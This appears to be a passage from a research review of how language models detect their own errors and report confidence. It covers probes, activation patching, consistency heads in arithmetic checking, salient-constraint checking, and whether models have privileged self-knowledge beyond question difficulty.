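Kumaran and colleagues argue that log-probability alone could never lead a model to reject its own answer, because the model has just chosen that answer over every alternative. This argument holds only for a choice between two options, not for open-ended questions like these. But their data do support the narrower claim that log-probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would flag (AUROC 0.48), while the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.74). Another version of the analysis, in the appendix, shows the same contrast (0.53 and 0.70).

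A probe of the hidden state at the line break predicted the verdict on wrong answers even better, with an AUROC of 0.96. That line break came before the request for a verdict, so Gemma's verdict was largely determined before the request appeared. Simple surface cues do not seem to explain this, since a classifier that used only the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached just 0.56 when predicting verdicts on all answers.

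The probe was much weaker at predicting which revisions would succeed. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe's AUROC was 0.61, meaning that it would rank a successful revision above a failed one 61% of the time. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict were both close to 0.5, or chance. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma represents whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. If so, the probe detects that representation only weakly.

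Patching again showed that the stored signal can affect the outcome. In a test on 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the hidden state at the line break brought it back to 0.89. In an otherwise intact run, erasing that state had no effect unless the team also erased the state at the answer's last token, which seems to carry much of the same information. The stored signal is therefore sufficient for most of Gemma's error detection, but not necessary.

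### Answers the model did not write

If Gemma's check depended only on the question, it would give every answer to that question the same verdict. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions and presented them to Gemma as a candidate's answers. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated field. It accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout.

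The questions were the same each time, so these differences must come from the answers. This is the study's best evidence that Gemma judges more than the question. Some of the rejections required little knowledge, though, since the name of a river clearly does not answer a question about a composer. The plausible answers were a stricter test because they belonged to the same category as the right answer.

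Gemma accepted a larger share, 59%, of its own wrong answers in this test. It had answered most of the 1,929 questions correctly, so it could often reject a candidate's answer because it differed from its own correct one. Its own errors came from questions where it had failed to produce the right answer. The higher rate therefore does not show that Gemma favours answers because they are its own.

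Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar overall results on 3,500 questions. It accepted 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.63, and revision raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 63.2%. In the patching experiment, however, removing the answer's content almost eliminated error detection in Gemma but reduced Qwen's d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Qwen kept more than half of its sensitivity with little information beyond the question. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this remaining sensitivity came from the question's difficulty.

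They also considered this explanation for Gemma. They estimated how reliably it knew each answer by asking every question 20 times with random sampling. The stored signal still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer and whether the new answer would be right, so it doesn't just measure how well Gemma knows the answer. The improvement was modest, though. Adding the signal to the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 for changing the answer, and from 0.92 to 0.93 for the new answer being right.

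Results were more mixed when Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team analysed only the "neither" cases, because Gemma approved nearly all its answers in the others. In the "neither" cases, it accepted 55% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, a d′ of just 0.53, and was more confident on average in the wrong answers it approved than in the right ones. The hidden state at the line break still predicted the verdict well, with an AUROC of 0.87, even though the verdict was often wrong.

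### Whether confidence affects behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether models act on their confidence when deciding whether to answer. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then was given them again with a fifth option for declining. It declined 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

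The probability GPT-4o had given its chosen option in the first round predicted which questions it would later decline. This probability had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The researchers found a similar relationship in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of questions.

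To test whether confidence causes the decision to answer or decline, or only predicts it, the team also steered Gemma's hidden states. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

These effects are large, but they partly follow from how the team built the steering signal. The team compared cases in which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining with cases in which the preference was slight. Steering the model along that difference should change how often it declines, whether or not the difference represents a belief about being right. The team also derived the signal from the probabilities of the options rather than from stated confidence.

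In another test, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than instructed. At 80% confidence, it declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma rarely declined under the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

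After seeing their own answers, the models separately stated their confidence. In all four models, this stated confidence also helped predict when they would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the options. But it was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that two partly separate confidence signals affect the decision to decline. They found no sign that Gemma's decisions also depended on further information about whether the answer was correct.

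### Confidence in an answer or readiness to stand by it

A signal that affects a model's behaviour but predicts accuracy less well may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in eight models. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later decided whether to send the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The probabilities of the answer options showed no reliable difference between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

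The gap could arise even if a model's confidence were just an estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose the model withholds every answer with confidence below 60%. Its confidence would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness less well, because some answers at 80% confidence are wrong and some at 40% are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could predict, and tested what was left. In four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but correctness with only 0.49.

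This result weakens the claim that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer. The evidence for that claim was that log-probability leaves much of stated confidence unexplained, but here the unexplained part did not consistently indicate whether the answer was right. It seems to reflect how likely the model is to keep its answer.

The finding may not hold everywhere. These four models answered multiple-choice questions, where the option probabilities capture a model's preferences more fully than the log-probability of a free-form answer does. In models that reasoned in writing first, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of the seven model-dataset combinations where Kumaran could compare them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes conflicting results on which of the two signals is better and finds that the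 ranking can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

The hidden states also predict the model's decision better than they predict whether its answer is correct. In Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, Kumaran found that a probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. In the error-detection study, the probe's score for Gemma 3 had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict and 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

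The contrast between 0.48 and 0.74 in that study needs the same caution. Every answer in the comparison was wrong, so the figures show that Gemma tends to flag errors it had already expressed doubt about, not how well either signal separates right answers from wrong ones. This would happen if Gemma had evaluated the answers, but also if familiar topics made it both more confident and more inclined to approve. When the team included right answers and predicted correctness instead, log-probability did slightly better than stated confidence (0.76 against 0.74).

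Log-probability may reflect more than fluency. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Qwen 2.5 7B which of two cities has more people. They measured how strongly the model favoured one city, using the scores from which it computes its probabilities. Among pairs with similar population ratios, the model was more often right when its preference was stronger, so the preference carried information about correctness beyond the objective difficulty of the comparison.

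As the difference in population grew, the model's preference became stronger when it chose correctly and weaker when it chose incorrectly. We would expect this if the preference measures evidence for the choice. When the evidence clearly favours one city, the model will usually pick the other only if noise narrowly outweighs that evidence, which leaves a weak preference. The signal that selects an answer can therefore also indicate whether the answer is likely to be right, without the model evaluating it afterwards.

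Log-probability does not fully explain stated confidence, but other cues could still influence it. Gemma's ratings could depend on how familiar the topic is, how well known the named person is, or whether the answer is the right type of thing. Some influences may push confidence in the wrong direction. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research that found circuits inside models that raise stated confidence on incorrect answers.

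A version of the swap experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers would swap the stored states for a right and a wrong answer to the same question, using answers of the same type that are equally familiar to the model. If the ratings still moved with the states, neither the question's difficulty nor the answer's familiarity could explain the change.

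## The case that self-checks match surface patterns

The signal that Gemma stores after an answer shows that the model evaluates the answer early, but not how it does so. The model could simply be detecting features that tend to accompany mistakes, such as two numbers that should agree and don't. Such a check catches errors that leave a visible trace but misses others, even when the model has the information needed to find them.

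Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found this kind of failure in sums that the models could do perfectly.

### Comparing digits

The team gave four small open models simple addition problems with worked solutions. In one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution states the sum and then repeats the total in a sentence, and the model has to complete "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The wrong solutions came in three versions:

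- "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" has an error only in the sum.
- "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" has an error only in the final answer.
- "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" has the same error in both places.

A reader who can't add could still reject the first two, because their numbers contradict each other. The third has no contradiction, so the only way to find its error is to add 5 and 8.

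Bertolazzi and colleagues paired each wrong solution with a right one and gave credit only if the model rejected the wrong one and accepted the right one. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that accepted everything would score zero.

| Model | Error in sum only | Error in final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
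| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Three of the four models did worse than chance on the consistent errors. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, strongly tended to call these solutions valid. The contrast was most striking in the mathematics model, which seemed to check almost perfectly except when the two wrong numbers agreed. Yet all four models always gave the right total when they had to complete the sum themselves.

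To see what the models were doing instead of adding, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined their attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one head in layer 12 shows high attention between matching digits in the sum and the final answer. If one is 16 and the other is 13, attention is high between the two 1s but not between the 6 and the 3. The head behaves the same way for a correct solution as for one that wrongly gives 16 in both places. The team found such heads, which they call consistency heads, in all four models, along with others that respond to mismatches.

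They then tested whether these heads determine the verdict. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions in which 16 appeared twice, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The text still contained no contradiction, but the six heads now attended as if it did. The model became much better at rejecting the wrong solutions. They used six randomly chosen heads as a control. Patching two to six heads also improved the other three models.

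A false sign of a mismatch was therefore enough to make the model reject the solution. But the team also multiplied the patched attention by 3.1 to 3.4, which gave the heads more influence than they normally have. The experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute to an ordinary verdict.

### A total that arrives too late

The models can add 5 and 8 but don't use the result when checking a solution, a problem Bertolazzi and colleagues trace to the order of the layers. They used a fast approximation to patching to identify the connections that matter most for each task. Those for checking a solution were mostly in the middle layers, and those for computing a sum were mostly in higher ones. Similarly, probes could reliably recover the correct total only from the higher layers.

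The order matters because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A total that first appears in layer 22 can't reach a comparison in layer 12, even one several words later, so the model compares the digits before it has the total that would expose the error.

The team tested this explanation by giving the early layers the missing information. After processing "5 + 8 = 1", Qwen-2.5-1.5B predicts the next digit, so its later layers should contain information about the correct digit, 3. The researchers took the hidden state from layer 22 at this point and added it to layer 1 at the next digit, where the text had a 6. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, while accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall much. Similar changes helped the other models, though Llama improved less.

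Differences between the models only partly fit this account. Phi-3 had the clearest information about the correct total in its middle layers, and it was also the best at catching consistent errors. But a probe also had moderate success finding the total in the middle layers of the mathematics model, which was the worst at catching these errors. A model may need to have the total early enough to do a real check, but it must also compare that total with what is written.

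*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) also suggests that a model can have the relevant information and fail to use it. On three-digit addition, probes could recover the correct answer from the model's hidden states even when the model wrote a wrong one. Probes also predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was right.

The Validation Gap experiments are narrow. Every problem adds two single-digit numbers, and the largest model has 3.8 billion parameters. The solutions came from templates, so the models were not checking their own answers, and they had to give a verdict in one word. If a model can write "5 + 8 = 13" before its verdict, the total is in the text and available even to its first layers. The layer problem may therefore not apply to written rechecks, although many of those change nothing for other reasons.

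A more general concern is that a circuit, a small set of a model's connections, can explain the model's successes but miss the causes of its failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, chooses between two names. The circuits agreed with the full model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test the arithmetic circuits, but Bertolazzi and colleagues had identified theirs using only pairs the models judged correctly. The patching and feedback experiments are more convincing about failures because they changed verdicts on errors the models usually missed.

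### Comparing with a number that is right

Comparing numbers can also be a real check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to play Countdown, a game about combining a few numbers to reach a target. The training rewarded correct answers and a set format, and the model learned to write out successive attempts and label each one. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it labelled a total of 34 "not 28" and kept trying until 40 × 14 / 20 gave 28, which it labelled "this works".

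The target is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by looking back at the target. When an attempt succeeded, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads placed at least a tenth of their attention on the target. On 300 problems that the model had solved, Lee and colleagues switched these heads off whenever the model was about to label an attempt. In nearly every case, it failed to recognise its correct solution and kept searching. Switching off only three heads, all in layer 17, had almost the same effect.

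These heads seem to do much the same job as the consistency heads, but they compare against a target that comes from the problem and is right by definition. Matching the target is therefore good evidence that an attempt has succeeded. Matching an earlier line shows only that a number was copied correctly, and that number may be wrong. In the solution that says 16 twice, the second 16 matches only an earlier mistake.

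Even in Countdown, comparing the total with the target doesn't establish that the total is right. In the sample that Lee and colleagues print, the model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10, when the answer is 6. It labels the attempt "not 28", which is true of both numbers, and moves on without correcting the error. If the error had produced 28, the attempt would have passed the check.

The team also tested only correct solutions that the model normally accepted, across 300 problems, so the results show that the three heads help it recognise success, but not that they help it catch errors. The check was harder to disable in a larger, general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With 351 heads switched off, this model usually rejected a correct solution at first but then recovered, in one case writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues infer that it has a larger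 mechanism for checking. They studied only checks against something in the prompt, which they distinguish from checks that depend on a model's own knowledge.

### Learning to sound sure

A model's stated confidence could also depend on surface patterns. The model might learn from its training text which expressions of certainty usually follow a request for a probability, without learning when they are justified.

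Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in the training data. They mainly studied OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. Each model answered a question and then gave the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers searched the training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer (the content texts) and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply (the confidence texts).

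They then estimated how much each text had influenced the stated confidence. Training on a text changes a model's internal numbers in a particular direction, called a gradient. The researchers computed one gradient for the training text and another for the whole exchange, including the stated confidence. The closer the two directions, the higher the estimated influence. With ten texts of each kind, every question allows 100 comparisons between a content text and a confidence text, which the researchers combined into a ratio:

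influence ratio = comparisons in which the content text scores higher / comparisons in which the confidence text scores higher

The ratio is above 1 when texts about the subject usually had more estimated influence than texts about confidence, and below 1 when they usually had less. Across five sets of questions, the ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B but 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, a smaller model from the same generation. The older OLMo-7B had a ratio of 1.16. Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty and suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to style.

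The contrast looks smaller when expressed as win rates. At a ratio of 0.78, the content text won about 44% of comparisons, and at 1.42 it won about 59%. One larger model and two smaller ones are also too few to show that size has an effect.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy. For OLMo2-13B, the content texts lost most of the comparisons but had the higher average influence, so the conclusion depends on how one summarises the scores. The search also relied on shared words, so it may have missed relevant texts that were worded differently.

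When the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratios barely changed, to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure of what drives a model's confidence should arguably change when that confidence is removed. The ratio may instead reflect how closely the training texts resemble the question and the request.

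Even a high ratio wouldn't show error detection. A model trained on texts about a singer could be confident because she is familiar, whether or not its answer about her is right.

Experiments on models' internals provide more direct evidence that some confidence has little to do with correctness. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two open models with about 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and measured how the model's confidence changed. If confidence tracked correctness, it should have risen. Sometimes it did, but in other cases it hardly moved or fell sharply.

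To find the components that inflate confidence, Zhao and colleagues used the cases in which it fell. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. In further tests with substituted answers, these components responded to the answer largely regardless of whether it was right. Weakening their effect in the Qwen model cut its calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11.

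This is good evidence for a general push towards high confidence, but the search was unlikely to find components that favour right answers, because it used only cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. The better calibration isn't conclusive either, since lowering every rating usually improves calibration in an overconfident model. Zhao and colleagues describe the components as only part of how the models estimate confidence.

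Wording in a model's reasoning may also affect its confidence. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that predicted confidence in nine models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, not as a stated rating. In a version of Qwen trained to reason, words such as "option" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and "double check" with lower confidence. The phrases most strongly associated with high confidence had little or no weight in predicting accuracy.

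The team then told the models to avoid the phrases that accompanied high confidence. This improved calibration in seven of the nine models, but telling them to use the phrases also improved it in five. For one model, avoiding the phrases reduced accuracy from 62% to 25%. The phrases may therefore reflect how a model is reasoning more than they cause its confidence.

### Checking the most prominent condition

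Much larger models also take shortcuts when they check claims. Suppose someone claims that a drug lowered blood pressure in older patients, and lowered it more than in younger ones. A report might clearly support the first part, but comparing its results for the two groups might show that the second is false. A model that checks only the first part will accept the claim.

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) use the term "salient-constraint checking" for checking a claim's most prominent detail and ignoring the rest. They argue that existing tests can't reveal this because most false claims in those tests have a single prominent detail changed, such as a number, so a model can reject them by checking only that detail. The team therefore created false claims whose most prominent part was true, with about 200 each about clinical trials, tables and charts.

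All eight commercial models tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones, for all three kinds of evidence. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts, while GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell by only 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points. The gap persisted in even the largest open Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, which rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims about clinical trials but 73.4% of the new ones. The new claims were often longer, but rewriting ordinary false claims in longer, more formal sentences did not make models accept them more often.

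Some models did well partly because they were strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83.1% of the new false claims about charts but accepted only 52.6% of the true ones, while Gemini accepted 75.6% of the true ones. These figures give a d′ of about 1.0 for both models, so they were about equally good at telling true claims from false ones. Claude was stricter, with a response bias of roughly +0.4, compared with −0.2 for Gemini.

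Changing Gemini's instructions shifted its bias. When told to list the parts of a claim and accept it only if the evidence supported every part, Gemini rejected more false claims but also more true ones. No wording removed this trade-off.

Giving models the separate facts they needed didn't consistently help either. Explaining how the facts fitted together did, which suggests that the models had trouble combining facts, not finding them. This differs from skipping a condition, because a model may consider every part of a claim and still fail to work out that one of them is false. In both cases, the models are doing more than matching digits, because they have to read the evidence to judge even the prominent part of a claim.

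The experiments on claims involve outside evidence, so Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test of self-checking. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. It then accepted or rejected each of its solutions and explained why. GPT-5-mini judged whether the verdict was right and whether the explanation identified the actual error. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

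| | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 129 | 173 |
| Rejected for the actual error | 19 | 30 |
| Rejected for another reason | 56 | 87 |
| Accepted | 54 | 56 |
| Right solutions | 69 | 27 |
| Accepted | 43 | 21 |
| Rejected | 26 | 6 |

GPT-4o-mini rejected its wrong solutions more often than its right ones. On GPQA, it rejected 58% of the wrong solutions and 38% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.5. On AIME, it rejected 68% and 22%, for a d′ of about 1.2, although the 22% is based on only 27 solutions. But on both sets of problems, its explanation identified the actual error in only about a quarter of the wrong solutions it rejected.

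The model detected more than half of its errors judging by its verdicts alone, but only 15% on GPQA and 17% on AIME judging by its explanations. The true figures could be higher, because a model may respond to an error that it can't describe, and the judge may have misclassified some explanations. The stricter instructions raised the number of errors correctly identified from 19 to 24 on GPQA and from 30 to 38 on AIME, but the model also rejected a few more correct solutions.

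Liu and colleagues varied which part of a claim contained the error but did not do the same for solutions, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini accepted wrong solutions because their most prominent conditions held. The model could also have rejected many solutions because the problems looked hard.

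## The case that models judge the question rather than their own answer

On the third view of self-checks, a model's confidence depends on its estimate of how hard a question is for language models in general, so it may reject its own solution without having found an error in it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on hard-looking questions can make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge. Adjusting confidence this way can even produce perfect calibration, as in the earlier example of a check that doesn't use the answer.

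### How much the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) tested how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, answered six sets of factual questions. The researchers then gave the same questions to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers that captures the general topic and form, but it is too small to know many of the answers. A classifier trained on those numbers predicted LLaMA's correctness with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83.

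Some of the clues are crude, such as the question's subject. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can do well just by recognising history questions. On the set with the highest score, LLaMA got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others. When Seo and colleagues tested the classifier on subject areas missing from its training data, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe of LLaMA's own hidden states also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, so the probe had relied on the subject too.

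The probe was still 0.13 better than the classifier, which Seo and colleagues attribute to LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge. But LLaMA may simply understand the questions better than a tiny encoder does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that, in three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, much of what looked like internal knowledge of correctness was question difficulty that human annotators could also see. A fairer comparison needs an observer about as capable as the model itself.

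### Predicting oneself and predicting others

If a model has privileged knowledge, it should predict its own correctness better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection by a strict version of this test, in which a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, fails to report it. In practice, researchers usually train two models on the same record of one model's behaviour and compare their predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this for claims about how Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B behave, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did.

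Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the test to correctness. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B wrote free-form answers to questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and a judge with access to the right answers graded them. The researchers then trained each model to predict which of its own answers, and which of the other model's, were right. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and another also saw the full response. The AUROCs were as follows:

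| Predictor | Whose answers | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen's | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama's | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did, especially when it could see the responses. If the models had privileged knowledge, each should have been the best predictor of its own correctness. Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%. A model that knows the right answer can recognise a wrong answer from either model.

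The question-only column is consistent with a slight self-advantage. Qwen led Llama by 0.031 on Qwen's own answers and by only 0.006 on Llama's. But with about 3,500 test questions, a difference this small could be noise, and the pattern reverses when the predictors see the responses.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. Judging other models did not make this general predictor less accurate. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). It also did better on Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853).

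The general predictor's lead suggests that experience with other models' successes and failures helps more than any advantage a model has in judging itself. It doesn't prove that models lack private information, because the general predictor had about eight times as many training examples as each specialised one.

### Twenty models with a similar sense of difficulty

Xiao and colleagues trained their main predictors, whereas Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied models' self-predictions without such training. They tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer a question correctly without some form of help, such as a Wikipedia passage or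 a worked solution, and separately recorded whether it could.

Two models can agree about which questions are harder but give different replies because one has a lower threshold for answering yes. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes a continuous level of confidence behind each yes or no and estimates how strongly those levels correlate between models. They then looked for common factors behind the correlations. A single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 48% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On legal questions two factors had similar weight, and on mathematics and programming the data did not fit the method's assumptions. The evidence that models agree about difficulty is therefore strongest for factual tasks.

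This shared sense was only partly accurate. On SQuAD, questions' scores on the main confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with their scores on the main performance factor. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which the models were reasonably divided in both confidence and results. Some of this drop is automatic, because leaving out extreme cases tends to lower any correlation. But the drop also suggests that the models' shared confidence matches their results mainly on questions that nearly all of them get right or nearly all get wrong.

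Moran and Whiting's main measure tests whether the more confident of two models also performs better. For each question, the confidence difference between models A and B is +1 if only A says it can answer, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they say the same. The performance difference is scored the same way, based on which model answers correctly.

| Question | Says it can answer | Gets it right | Confidence difference | Performance difference |
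|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | A only | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | B only | B only | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Both | Both | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A only | B only | +1 | −1 |

Kendall's τ-b measures how well the two columns of differences agree in their ordering. It compares every pair of questions. Questions 1 and 2 are concordant, because both differences are higher for question 1. Questions 3 and 4 are discordant, because question 4 has the higher confidence difference but the lower performance difference. Of the six pairs, three are concordant, one is discordant, one ties on confidence and one ties on performance, so

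τ-b = (3 − 1) / √((6 − 1) × (6 − 1)) = 0.4

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The logic is easier to see with covariance, a simpler measure of how two quantities vary together. Let c be 1 when a model says it can answer and p be 1 when it answers correctly. Then

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = [cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B)] − [cov(c_A, p_B) + cov(c_B, p_A)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the second measures how well it predicts the other model's. If both models judge only the kind of difficulty that questions pose for both of them, and they are equally good at the task, the brackets should be about equal and the result close to zero.

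This works only if the models are similar in ability. If B never answers correctly and always predicts that it won't, every term involving B drops out, leaving only cov(c_A, p_A). A could then score well by recognising hard questions, without any knowledge specific to itself.

Across all pairs of models, the average τ-b was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, both slightly above chance. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems, so knowing which model was more confident was almost no help in predicting which would be right.

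A single yes or no could hide small differences in confidence. Moran and Whiting partly addressed this by choosing a typical model for each benchmark, with two for SQuAD, and asking each one the same confidence question 20 times. The average judgement of all the models predicted the chosen model's correctness better than its own 20 replies did in six of seven cases, and about equally well in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group average and 0.62 for its own replies. But averaging many judges cancels out their individual mistakes, so the group could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge about its own answers.

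### Solving the problem to judge whether one can

On the MATH problems, the more confident model was more likely to be right, even among models of similar accuracy (average τ-b 0.072). Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had been trained for reasoning, where the median τ-b was 0.129. The relationship was not statistically significant in pairs where both or neither had this training.

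The reasoning models often solved the problem when asked only whether they could. Moran and Whiting detected this with a simple rule that looked for features such as calculation words, numbered steps and replies longer than 120 words. A model that has just worked through a problem has evidence about that problem, while a model that hasn't can judge only by how hard it looks. Comparing the two therefore shows how much attempting a problem helps a model judge whether it can solve it.

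Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because they define metacognition as assessing a capability without exercising it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reach a similar conclusion using a different criterion, which is that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Likewise, a third party could give the problem to the same model and see what it writes, using no more computation than the model's own attempt.

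This definition combines privileged access with self-monitoring, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) separates them. A model that internally simulates its own response has privileged access, because nobody could recover that response from the prompt alone, but it may not be monitoring the process that produces the response. On this account, a silent attempt at the problem could involve privileged access without self-monitoring. An attempt written out in full is less private, since anyone can read it.

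People also judge how well they have learned an answer by trying to recall it, and this seems to teach them something about themselves. But reaching an answer is not good evidence that the answer is right. A model that makes a mistake along the way may still conclude that it can solve the problem.

Whether solving the problem counts as self-knowledge matters less for error detection. If a model finds its mistake by redoing the problem, the check is still real, even though another model could find the mistake the same way.

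### Questions on which models differ

Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so it is hard to tell whether an observer has matched a model's private information or found a substitute for it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

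Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and B's hidden states reveal exactly whether B will be right but contain nothing specific to A. Predictions of A's results from B's states would be correct 800 times. If predictions from A's own states were also correct 800 times, the tie would suggest that A has no privileged knowledge of its own correctness. But on the 200 questions where the models' results differ, predictions from B's states would always be wrong, while those from A's would be correct about 160 times if their errors were spread evenly across all the questions.

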